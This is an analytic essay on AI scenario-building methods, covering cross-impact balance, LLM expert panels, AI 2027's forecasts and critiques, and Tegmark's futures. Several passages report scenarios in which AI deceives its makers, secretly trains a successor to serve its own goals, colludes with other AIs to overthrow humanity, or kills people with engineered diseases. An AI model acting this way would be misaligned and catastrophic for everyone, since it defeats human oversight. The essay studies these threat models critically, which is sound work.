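Access and safety are almost perfectly correlated in this set. Both scenarios with open access score 1 or 2 for safety, and all three with controlled access score 4 or 5. An official who tests a policy on open models against the set can't tell whether a bad result comes from openness or from poor safety. This is the problem of correlated axes again, even though the set began with five drivers. Five scenarios can't vary five drivers fully independently, but a sixth, with open access and good safety, would have separated access from safety.

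The correlation has some basis, since people can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. The Government Office for Science's updated *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) lists this as one way its drivers influence each other. But it also notes that open models make some safety work easier, because outsiders can test them and study how they work inside. An open and fairly safe world is therefore at least worth considering.

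For the update, officials separated job losses from the use of AI, because firms can use AI widely without replacing many people. There are now six drivers, each scored on a five-point scale, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sets of scores. The report says the method is the same as before, but it explains how the team eliminated combinations only for the original set. The Centre for Future Generations had rejected job losses as a driver because it saw them as a consequence of other drivers. Both choices make sense for their users. A government responsible for employment and benefits, for example, needs scenarios in which job losses vary.

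In the new set, the Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider use, though it acknowledges that laws, costs or distrust, for instance, could keep people from using powerful systems. Two of its scenarios share the lowest capability score but differ in how widely people use AI. The earlier set also separated capability from use at the top of the scale, with a scenario that scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use. That scenario seems worth restoring, because a ministry that plans for fast progress should know what happens to its plan if few organisations adopt the resulting systems.

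### Letting experts' answers form the groups

Some studies have too many combinations to sort by discussion. Kilian and colleagues, in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control*, used 14 drivers with 47 values in total, which combine in 15,116,544 ways. Even the pairs of values, of which there are about a thousand, would be a lot to discuss in a meeting.

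Convergence Analysis describes how researchers surveyed experts on how each driver would turn out, then used a computer to find the four scenarios that best captured clusters in the answers. They called these "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence". With this method, the people who write the stories don't choose the groupings, and the drivers can depend on each other.

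Convergence Analysis objects that the clusters describe what experts expect, so they can be no more reliable than those experts' forecasts. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the dates AI researchers gave shifted by decades depending on how the question was worded, which is a reason to doubt their forecasts. A future that no expert expects also won't form a cluster, however coherent it is. The method is therefore better suited to studying how expert opinion divides than to preparing for surprises.

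### Scoring how drivers push one another

Cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, replaces outright bans with scores. Experts judge how strongly each state of one driver supports or hinders each state of another. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, set the method out in formulas. A scenario *z* picks one state for every driver, and *zᵢ* is the state it picks for driver *i*. The total support for state *l* of driver *j* is

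θⱼ,ₗ(*z*) = Σ Cᵢ→ⱼ(*zᵢ*, *l*), summed over every driver *i* other than *j*,

where C is the expert's score for that influence. The scenario is consistent if, for every driver, the state it picks has at least as much support as any alternative. In other words, no driver gets a stronger push towards a state it isn't in.

A small example has three drivers: rivalry between two countries (high or low), a treaty to limit AI (yes or no), and the leading country's lead (narrow or wide). The scores are invented:

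| | Push towards high rivalry | Push towards a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **High rivalry** | | −2 |
| **Low rivalry** | | +2 |
| **Treaty** | −2 | |
| **No treaty** | +1 | |
| **Narrow lead** | +1 | +1 |
| **Wide lead** | 0 | −1 |

A push towards low rivalry or no treaty has the opposite sign. A narrow lead increases rivalry because either side could win, but it also makes a treaty more likely because neither side would be giving up a commanding position. Nothing in the example affects the lead, so both states of the lead are always acceptable.

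To check a combination, add up the pushes on each driver. With high rivalry, no treaty and a narrow lead, rivalry gets +1 from the missing treaty and +1 from the narrow lead. The total is positive, so rivalry should be high, and it is. The treaty gets −2 from high rivalry and +1 from the narrow lead. That total is negative, so there should be no treaty, and there isn't one. The combination supports itself. Here are all eight:

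| Rivalry | Treaty | Lead | Total for high rivalry | Total for a treaty | Supports itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | Narrow | +2 | −1 | Yes |
| High | Yes | Narrow | −1 | −1 | No |
| Low | Yes | Narrow | −1 | +3 | Yes |
| Low | No | Narrow | +2 | +3 | No |
| High | No | Wide | +1 | −3 | Yes |
| High | Yes | Wide | −2 | −3 | No |
| Low | Yes | Wide | −2 | +1 | Yes |
| Low | No | Wide | +1 | +1 | No |

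Four combinations remain, two for each lead: a hostile world without a treaty and a calm world with one. A workshop that used a two-by-two grid of rivalry and treaty would have written four scenarios, two of which would be inconsistent by these scores.

With a large matrix, a computer can start from any combination, move every driver to its best-supported state, and repeat until nothing changes. Sometimes it never settles. If the example starts with high rivalry, a treaty and a narrow lead, rivalry and the treaty both switch, giving low rivalry and no treaty. Then both switch back, and the cycle repeats forever. If they change one at a time instead, the world ends up calm if rivalry eases before the treaty collapses, and hostile if the treaty collapses first. The scores don't determine the order, so whoever writes the scenario has to choose it.

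The scores also need checking. Changing any one number in the table by a single point leaves the same four survivors, but adding an influence that the analyst forgot can matter more. If high rivalry encouraged spying and so pushed the lead towards narrow by +1, the hostile world with a wide lead would no longer support itself. The matrix also has no stable scenario in which rivals sign a treaty, yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control agreements in 1972 while they were still rivals. An analyst who had that case in mind might score rivalry as a reason to want a treaty.

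### Why a self-supporting scenario isn't an equilibrium

A scenario is consistent if no driver would have more support if only its own state changed. The test for an equilibrium has the same form, with actors in place of drivers and payoffs in place of support totals.

But a score of +2 records an analyst's opinion about influence, not what any government gains. In the example, the calm world with a treaty is consistent with the scores, yet one country might profit by secretly breaking the treaty. The matrix wouldn't show this, because "break the treaty in secret" isn't a state of any driver and the matrix doesn't include the countries themselves.

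The two cafés deciding whether to open on Sundays illustrate this gap. An analyst who had noticed that neighbouring shops tend to keep the same hours could score "A stays closed" as +2 for "B stays closed", and vice versa. Both cafés staying closed would then be a consistent scenario, even though each owner earns more by opening while the other is closed. Cross-impact balance can remove scenarios that conflict with what experts believe about influences, but if the outcome depends on what people stand to gain, somebody also has to work out their payoffs.

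### Language models as the expert panel

Scoring a full matrix is slow. Ross and Ross studied Germany's energy transition using 15 drivers with three states each, which gives about 14 million combinations and a matrix of 1,890 scores. At one minute per score, people would need more than 31 hours, not counting time to discuss disagreements. So Ross and Ross had a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play all five members of an expert panel, with specialities such as policy, infrastructure and public attitudes. They instructed the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but required them to settle on one score for each influence and say how confident they were.

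The researchers then simulated 10,000 pathways from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps. To see which results held up, they varied the scores at random, with larger variations where the panel had been less confident. Finally, they had the same model play ten interest groups, including industry, trade unions and environmentalists, which together chose one pathway. That pathway reached net-zero emissions, but this isn't much of a finding, because the panel had been instructed to prefer such pathways. The pathway's sharp tightening of climate policy in 2045 came from a random draw.

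Ross and Ross say the process takes days instead of months, and they kept more than 250,000 words of transcript so that others can trace each score. But an argument between five characters played by one model differs from disagreement between five people with separate careers, because the characters could all repeat the same mistake from the same training data. The paper, which has not been peer reviewed, reports no comparison with a human panel, so it shows that the procedure can be carried out but not whether the scores are good.

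*Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares models with people using the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise. Panels of five simulated experts did the same kind of task in two rounds, and the study compared their answers with those of human panels, including one on how AI might change a ransomware attack. Few human studies are suitable, because they must include individual answers and have appeared after the model's training data ends, or the model might reproduce answers it was trained on. Both models in the ransomware test gave estimates of the ransom's size that were below the baseline from before language models existed, which looks odd. The tests cover only estimates of particular risks, so a model could do well on them and still estimate poorly how a treaty affects rivalry.

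*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records that some participants worried about how new the approach is and how little evidence supports it. Many still wanted to test it, because human experts are scarce and expensive, and few know both AI and the field at risk. A team could have a language model fill in a draft matrix several times, then ask people about the scores that change between runs. This would save time, but it would miss any mistake the model makes in every run.

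### A planner that produces sequences

Language models can also write the stories, but Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that such stories often read smoothly but contradict themselves. They also criticise morphological analysis and cross-impact balance for producing a set of conditions instead of a sequence of events. Ross and Ross partly provide a sequence by using five-year steps, but a step from "medium" to "high" doesn't show who did what.

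Their own program, Polyscene, uses a logic-based planner. An analyst describes who the actors are, what they want, which events are possible and what each event changes. She can also set rules that must always hold, for example that an oil embargo lasts only as long as the cartel behind it stays united. The program then finds the outcomes that a limited number of events could lead to, without favouring familiar outcomes, and returns one scenario for each with its full chain of events.

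In one trial, the planner started from relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Six countries make 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of wars. The planner returned eight scenarios, which together included wars between five of the pairs. Among these were all three wars that had broken out among the six countries by the start of 2026. In another trial, on shipping, its scenarios included the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the production stops of January 2024.

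Five pairs drawn at random would include a given three only about 2 per cent of the time, but an informed analyst's list would be a better comparison, because nobody who knew the region would draw at random. Hindsight is a larger worry. The starting data came from 2021, but Abdelwahed and colleagues published in October 2026, after the wars had begun, and people who know the outcome can easily write rules that lead to it. A fairer test would be to fix the rules now and compare their results with the wars and blockages that come next.

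## Writing one trajectory in detail

Suppose a team has chosen its drivers: fast automation of AI research, rivalry between the United States and China, and no treaty. It must still work out who does what in which month, and why nobody stops them. Writers usually fill in that sequence one period at a time.

The writers start with measured trends, such as growth in the computing power used to train AI, and extend them by a few months or a year. They describe the world at the end of that period, then ask how each main actor would respond, much as Wack did with the government of Iran. Those responses set the starting point for the next period and may change the trends. If a later period depends on something that an earlier one ruled out, the writers go back and revise.

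Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has also worked at OpenAI, used a simple version of this method in his 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and repeated the process for each later year. He meant to continue to AGI and beyond, but he admits in the introduction that he "chickened out" and published only the years up to 2026.

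He went further in April 2025 with AI 2027, which he wrote with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. In the story, a fictional American company named OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027, and China steals the company's model. AI systems then take over AI research and improve so fast that superintelligence exists by December. The story has two endings, and in the one its writers consider likelier, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

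### Fifteen months of drafts

In the AXRP podcast interview *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he wrote the first draft of AI 2027 in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined about six months later, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Hundreds of people reviewed the text before publication.

The team built only part of the story from earlier forecasts. Its forecast of computing power came early, and the numbers went straight into the story. For the goals that an AI might develop, the team listed hypotheses and used the one it found most plausible, which Lifland recalls giving a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how soon superintelligence would follow, mostly came later. They influenced the spacing of some events, but Lifland describes them as otherwise mainly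 an explanation of the team's reasoning. The supporting documents are therefore not independent evidence for the dates in the plot.

The order of work mattered because a detailed story is hard to change. When the project began, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about 2027. It had slipped to 2028 by publication, but the team kept the original date because moving the whole plot would have taken a lot of work. In early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead of its rivals, so giving one company, OpenBrain, a dominant lead seemed like the natural default. The race had tightened by the time the story came out, which Lifland thinks the team could probably have foreseen, but they kept the single leader because changing one part of the plot affected all the others. A team could reduce the problem by dating events relative to one another for as long as possible and setting calendar dates last.

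Choosing the most probable event at every step can make the whole trajectory improbable. If a major shock has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, the likeliest next month is always one without a shock. But the chance of at least one shock over five years is about 84 per cent, so a five-year scenario without any is unlikely. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably contains too few strange events. Drawing a few at random would help, though critics would then object, correctly, that each of those events is far-fetched.

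### Asking what each actor would do

The theft of OpenBrain's model shows how the authors reason about an actor's decisions. In the story's 2026, Chinese intelligence believes it can probably steal a model only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. The spies could take a fairly modest model immediately, or wait for a better one and risk OpenBrain becoming too secure to steal from. They wait until February 2027 and take a model that can triple the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms.

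The same reasoning applies to an AI whose goals differ from those of its makers. Kokotajlo argued that such an AI would do better to stay at its company than to try the escape people often imagine, because the leading companies own most of the advanced chips and an escaped copy might get caught. If people trusted the AI, it could end up making the company's decisions, and later the government's. In the story it therefore stays and secretly trains its successor to serve its own goals.

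Lifland's interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that this plan looks less attractive if three companies have equally good AI, since capturing one would bring much less power. Lifland wasn't sure, because a government might come to rely on only one of the three. Either way, a later step in the plot partly depends on the simplifying assumption of a single leading company, so a writer who relaxed it would have to work out the AI's best move again.

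### From a measured trend to a date

The dates are based on time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 15-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extended this trend to the superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times faster than a company's best engineer, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every engineer it employs. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months, while Lifland's estimate was 10 years. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that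 the doubling time would stay constant, 45 per cent that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the last, and 10 per cent that doublings would slow down.

Taking 2,000 hours as a working year, these inputs give the following dates:

| Horizon required | Doubling time stays at 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10 per cent less time |
|---|---|---|
| **1.5 months** (10 doublings) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
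| **10 years** (about 16 doublings) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The table leaves out smaller adjustments for cost, speed and unreleased models, and any help AI gives its own developers. Even so, it shows how much the date depends on the shape of the curve. If every doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. On that assumption the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, so even requiring a horizon of a thousand years can't push the date past that month.

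Lifland expects the curve to accelerate mainly because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so the curve must eventually reach infinity. That seems right, but it could happen in 2028 or 2045. Filan suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well and get 2045, and Lifland replied that such forecasts can't currently avoid this problem.

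The forecasters' overall estimates, which also accounted for factors outside their models, put the superhuman coder later than the story did. Lifland's median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028, and a group of three professional forecasters gave 2033. All of them thought 2027 was possible. A month after publication, Lifland revised the time-horizon model in response to feedback, and its median moved from 2027 to 2029.

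Other errors surfaced later. The published model exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. In one example, a bug in the code made the speed-up halfway to that milestone 3.06 instead of 1.87. The bug changed the model's median by about nine months. The model also ignored diminishing returns by assuming that progress doubles whenever AI doubles the speed of research, even though discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Lifland gives the extreme example of an AI that makes research a million times faster but would make very little progress because algorithms are already almost as efficient as they can be when it arrives.

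### Squeezing years of research into four months

The next step is from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, which can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) first estimated how long human researchers would need to make this step without help from the new AI and without more chips. They gave a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, making the time needed zero. Otherwise, their median was four years. Combining the two cases lowers the median to about 3.4 years.

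They then estimated how much faster the work would go with AI. Coding itself might go about 100 times faster, but experiments would still take time to run and people would still choose most of them. So they multiplied several smaller gains:

| Source of the gain | Estimated effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Giving the most valuable project most of the chips for a while | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
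| Wasting less computing time on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Designing experiments that test more at once | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots, because every copy is the same | 0.8 to 1 times |

These combine to about 5.8, and the authors settled on 5. For the superhuman researcher at the end of the step, they used 25.

If the multiplier grows by the same percentage for each equal share of the work, the time the step takes is

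T = H × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a),

where H is the time humans would need alone, a is the multiplier at the start and b the multiplier at the end. With the authors' numbers, that is 3.4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5 = 0.34 years, or four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation gave 0.3 years. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so the forecast puts the superhuman researcher in July. The plot puts it in August.

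The multiplier of 5 is hard to trust, and the authors say it is a guess. They got it by multiplying gains, a method that gave 417 when they applied it to the next step, the superhuman researcher. They thought 417 was too high and turned to surveys of researchers, which gave 26 and 24. They acknowledge that rejecting the method there is a reason to think the 5 should be lower. The surveys also have problems. One of their inputs came from eight friends of the authors who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

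Changing the inputs one at a time, and then two together, moves the date as follows:

| Assumption | Time for the step | Superhuman researcher arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' numbers | 4 months | July 2027 |
| Multiplier starts at 2 instead of 5 | 7 months | October 2027 |
| Humans alone would need twice as long | 8 months | November 2027 |
| Multiplier starts at 2 and reaches only 5 | 13 months | April 2028 |
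| AI gives no speed-up | 3.4 years | August 2030 |

Someone who thinks one input is wrong by a factor of two should therefore expect a delay of only a few months. To expect this step to take years, they would have to reject most of the speed-up. Four outside forecasters gave a median of 0.55 years, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 2.1 years.

The later steps extrapolate much further. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate is that humans alone would need 95 years for the last step to superintelligence, with a range from 2.4 years to a million. In the scenario, AI completes it in about two months because the research speedup is by then rising from 250-fold to 2,000-fold. Nobody has observed even a 25-fold speedup, so there is no measured trend to extend. The authors accept that uncertainty grows sharply after 2026. Their median forecast for superintelligence was April 2028, four months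 later than the date in the scenario.

The table holds the March 2027 starting date fixed, but a later start would probably slow the later steps too. If coding takes longer to automate than expected, one likely reason is that each unit of research and computing power yields less capability than assumed, which would also make the step to a superhuman researcher harder. Lifland treats the lengths of the two periods as strongly correlated.

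### How the authors' dates have moved

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point. It also included diminishing returns.

Lifland gave more recent figures on the AXRP podcast. The episode came out in August 2026 but was evidently recorded months earlier, since he describes Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as recent. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, meaning AI that beats top human experts at practically every mental task, had moved from 2028 to 2030, though he still gave it about a 20 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland's median was 2035 for AGI and 2032 for automated coding, compared with his earlier 2030 for the more demanding superhuman coder. He expected to bring his dates forward slightly because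 of Opus 4.6 and the rapid growth in revenue from Anthropic's coding tool. The estimates had thus moved later during 2025 and begun to move slightly earlier again in early 2026.

A median can move without the most likely year changing much. Lifland said the most likely year for AGI was still around 2028 or 2029 for both of them. Their medians are later because they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow in the 2030s, so if AGI doesn't come fairly soon, it could take a long time.

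Future revisions may have less evidence to draw on. By the time of the interview, the best models could do most of METR's tasks, so the measure was close to its limit. Researchers had hoped to measure how much AI speeds up real work instead, but that requires people to do some of their work without AI, and few were willing.

### Letting other people play the actors

An author working alone can easily make every actor do what the plot needs. In a role-play exercise, a different person plays each actor. The organisers give each player a goal and some private information. For example, the head of an AI company might know that its newest model failed a safety test, while the president knows only what the company chooses to report. Players negotiate and choose their moves in rounds, and a referee decides what happens next.

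According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, more than a dozen such exercises informed AI 2027, and the organisation has now run over 30. Each takes four hours and involves 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. The game starts in the story's April 2027, just after the American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. AI Futures Project chose this moment because it thinks the story is nowhere near a robust prediction beyond that point, when it expects governments to consider extreme measures.

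Most games end with superintelligence. In some, governments do little and the leading company ends up with the power, and in others China invades Taiwan. A few have led to a third world war. Cyberattacks happen in every game, but every game starts with a successful one, so we can't infer much about how common they would be otherwise. The 30 games share an opening and have much the same rules, so they aren't 30 independent pieces of evidence. If the organisers are wrong about how fast AI improves, the mistake affects every game.

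Intelligence Rising is an older exercise in which players run AI companies and governments over a longer stretch of the future. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. It reports that races between players were destabilising, and that players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change a game's direction. These patterns are experienced facilitators' observations, so they are useful prompts for a writer but don't measure how often real treaties would fail.

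Players' choices are weak evidence of what real leaders would do. A player can start a war without real consequences, while a president has to think about voters, allies and soldiers. A player can also nationalise a company just by declaring it, without being slowed by lawyers or a reluctant ministry. People who volunteer for a game about AI probably take AI more seriously than the average minister does, and they may expect drama because the game is about a crisis.

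Role-play is more useful for finding moves than for estimating their probability. If several groups find that the company can avoid government control by moving its computers to an ally's territory, the writer should explain why the company in her story doesn't. She can learn of such a move from a single game, even if the players are unrealistic in other ways.

### The defenders who stood still

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that the scenario seems to leave out a whole group of actors, because the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the same story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and robots covering the land with factories by 2030. If the strongest AI can build those factories, he argued, the second-strongest should be able to put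 sensors and air filters in buildings.

Buterin's main example is the story's ending, in which AI secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases and then triggers them with a chemical spray. He estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection and quarantine by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Constant genetic monitoring of the environment would make it hard to spread a disease unnoticed. He doesn't claim that people would win such a war comfortably, but an AI that already holds a strong position has a lot to lose, so a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

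Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would find many flaws, but if software makers had one too, they could fix the flaws before releasing their products. A person facing a superhumanly persuasive AI could have help from another AI almost as capable. He says all these arguments hold only if the attacking AI does not control local security forces, cannot disable everyone's defences by hacking, and does not control what people hear so completely that they don't bother to defend themselves.

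Kokotajlo reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* and replied in the comments that he saw no contradiction. As he pictures 2028, the leading AI companies buy, merge with or crush their competitors, so the new technologies belong almost entirely to AIs working for OpenBrain or its Chinese counterpart. Officials have no trustworthy second AI to advise them, because the Chinese one is also working against its makers, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway. He accepted that Buterin's defences might prevent a sudden, total victory by the AIs, but not that they would win the war. Even if France protected its power grid from hackers, it would still have to defeat a robot army built by the world's two largest economies.

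This reply makes the plot more coherent, but Kokotajlo concedes that, as far as he remembers, the story doesn't explain what happened to the competitors, so readers can't examine the step his answer depends on. That step isn't obvious, because rival companies' owners might refuse to sell and other governments would have strong reasons to keep an independent AI industry. It is also harder to believe if several companies are nearly level, which Lifland now considers more likely than a single clear leader.

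More competitors wouldn't necessarily protect people, though. Lukas Finnveden replied in the same discussion that AIs from different companies might all have goals their makers didn't intend, and could agree to overthrow humanity and share the gains. Tom Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't betray the others for a reward. Human promises are more believable because courts and laws back them, and an AI's partners in a coup would already know that it cheats. Finnveden thought people probably wouldn't offer enough, even if a deal could save them. The two disagree about what each side would gain, so knowing how capable the AIs are wouldn't settle the question.

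### For each advance, who else gets it?

Buterin's objection suggests a test writers can apply while drafting. For each advance in the story, they can write down who else gets it, when, and what they do with it. The table below shows how part of this test might look for AI 2027. In the last two columns, China's theft and the three-to-nine-month gap between OpenBrain and its rivals come from the story, and the other entries are possibilities to investigate.

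| Advance | Who else might get it, and when | What they might do |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of AI copies that hack almost as well as the best people (January 2027) | China within weeks, by theft; other companies in three to nine months | Find and repair flaws in their own software |
| Superhuman persuasion (end of 2027) | Rival companies some months later, if they are still independent | Sell officials an AI adviser that checks OpenBrain's advice |
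| Robots that build more robots (2028) | Other countries, if they can buy or copy the machines | Produce air filters, sensors and defences against drones |
| Cures for cancer and ageing (by 2029) | Hospitals and health ministries, once the treatments go on sale | Use the same knowledge to detect and block new diseases |

The timing needs as much care as the list of names. A defence that arrives six months after the attack is useless, and filters have to go into millions of buildings, whereas an attacker may need only one laboratory. It's also possible that nobody else gets the advance. The story explains, for example, that OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself in early 2027 because it considers them dangerous and wants to use them for its own research. The missing mergers of 2028 need a similar explanation, in a scene where the rivals' owners, competition authorities and foreign governments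 each decide whether to give in.

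## Asking whether anyone can choose the future described

AI 2027 leaves out the scene in which the owner of a rival to OpenBrain decides whether to sell the company and an official decides whether to block the sale. Nobody in that scene would be choosing what the world of 2028 should be like, yet authors often present a set of scenarios by asking readers which future they want.

People who present futures as options assume that some actor, such as a government or humanity as a whole, could pick one and bring it about. This assumption fails when actors compete, because each can choose only its own actions, and the future results from all of those actions combined. It may be a future that every actor would have rejected. In the table of the two cafés, one owner picks a row and the other picks a column, so neither can pick a cell.

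This objection applies when an author asks which future is best but doesn't say who would have to do what to reach it, or whether they would still want to once they saw what everyone else was doing. It doesn't apply to scenarios that people only prepare for, such as the ruined harvests that Fazer examined. Nor does it imply that the outcome is inevitable or that the descriptions on the list are wrong.

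### Twelve futures and a poll

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve things that could happen if people create superintelligence, or fail to. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tegmark co-founded. The last column below adds the conditions each future would need in order to last.

| Outcome | What happens | What would keep it that way |
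|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live in peace under property rights | The strongest AIs go on respecting the property of the weakest owners |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds live in peace without property, on a guaranteed income | Nobody manages to build up private power |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | The AI's control |
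| Protector god | An AI looks after people so discreetly that many doubt it exists | The AI's control |
| Gatekeeper | An AI interferes only to prevent another superintelligence | The AI's control |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | The AI's control |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use what it invents | Its owners keep it confined, and no rival builds a stronger one |
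| Conquerors | AI takes over and gets rid of humans | Nobody is left to reverse it |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who regard them as worthy heirs | Nobody is left to reverse it |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans some AI research | The state reaches everywhere that researchers could go |
| Reversion | Society gives up modern technology, as the Amish did | Every country gives it up |
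| Self-destruction | Humans die out before anyone builds superintelligence | Nobody is left to reverse it |

The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Survey* let visitors to the institute's website vote for the future they preferred. Tegmark explained the reason for the vote in IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*. He had misgivings about every scenario, however positive he tried to make it sound, but he thought people cooperate when they picture a good outcome, whereas a focus on risk divides them.

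Agreement helps, because people who want the same thing have less to fight about. But a vote only records how people rank outcomes, and even when the ranking is unanimous, incentives may keep people from acting on it. Both café owners would vote to have both cafés closed on Sundays rather than both open, yet both would open next Sunday. Reversion has the same problem on a larger scale. If every country but one gave up modern technology, the remaining country could conquer the others, so each would want guarantees before it gave up anything.

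Tegmark does consider whether some of these worlds would last, and he doubts that several superintelligences could stay in balance for millennia. He writes that if competing groups each controlled one, the group that thought its own was strongest might strike first. He suspects that a world with several AIs would become a world with one. In that case somebody could choose from much of the list, but that might be an AI or a dictator rather than the people who voted.

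Hanson, the economist who argues for simple baselines, disputes that premise in his review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*. *Life 3.0* opens with a small team whose program redesigns itself four times in five hours. Within months the team takes over the news media and then the world, and no other team comes close. Hanson finds little support for this in the book beyond Tegmark's suspicion that there is a simple and powerful design for AI still to be found. He replies that technology has mostly improved gradually and that teams have usually had modest leads. A team that found a way to grow fast enough could stay ahead, but that is little evidence that any team will find one.

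Hanson objects to the fast takeover and the single winner, not to offering a list of choices. If he is right, though, no one could impose about half of Tegmark's futures.

### A prediction next to a rescue

*AI 2027* seems to present the future even more as a choice, because its story splits at a decision. An oversight committee learns that OpenBrain's newest AI may be working against its makers. In the "race" ending the company keeps using it, and in the "slowdown" ending the company stops. But *AI 2027* says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its aim was accuracy.

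The two endings of *AI 2027* are different kinds of scenario. According to its notes on method, the writers weren't trying to reach any particular ending when they first wrote it, and the good ending was harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. So the race is an attempt at prediction, while the slowdown is closer to a normative scenario, in which the writer knows the destination and looks for a route. Printed side by side, the two endings look equally achievable.

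*Thoughts on AI 2027* gives the opinion of one reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants to halt the most advanced AI work, and not that of the institute. The reviewer calls the race the only realistic path and the slowdown an exercise in hope, though a worthwhile one if the writers label it clearly. The reviewer expects that if either the United States or China stopped and went back to older models, the other would overtake it, and that if both stopped, people who wanted to continue would take the models to other countries. The reviewer thinks only a worldwide ban would be likely to work, and expects both powers to cheat on any deal.

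The argument about overtaking depends on what leaders believe. A president who expects a two-month lead to decide the next war will keep going when the rival stops, but one who expects the next model to kill everyone has no reason to build it, whatever the rival does. The MIRI reviewer doubts that either Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take the danger seriously enough, though a frightening accident could change their minds. The reviewer also warns against assuming that countries must race or can't make binding agreements.

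### Endings that nobody decides

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, also gives each of its five scenarios two endings, but in at least two scenarios no decision determines which one happens. In the plateau story, a company called FrontierAI gambles on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. If the result disappoints, investors leave and people settle into using cheap, modest AI tools. If it succeeds, a rival publishes a comparable model four months later, outsiders break its safeguards, and hackers use it. In the take-off story, the ending depends on whether the AIs that run most of the world are well disposed towards people or have only pretended to be.

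The objection doesn't apply to these pairs. An official can't choose to have the training run fail, but she can help small companies improve their security in case it succeeds.

Competition matters earlier, in the part of the story that both take-off endings share. FrontierAI skips safeguards on a model for its own use because they take time. American officials see open models as a security threat, but they approve a new one because they worry that Beijing would supply the world if America closed its own. The Chinese company UnboundAI publishes two superintelligent models despite serious doubts, because it fears American dominance. A terrorist group later uses one of them to plan an attack with an engineered virus. Each decision made sense to whoever took it. Özcan and colleagues write that today's policy decisions will shape the outcomes for decades. That may be so, but a reader would have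 to work out whose decision could have changed any of these steps.

In the happier take-off ending, people do pause in 2032 to decide what kind of future is worth pursuing. By then, according to the Centre for Future Generations, AI has helped a de facto global government to emerge. The scene depends on this government, because without it nobody could make that choice.

### Four strategies, or four predictions

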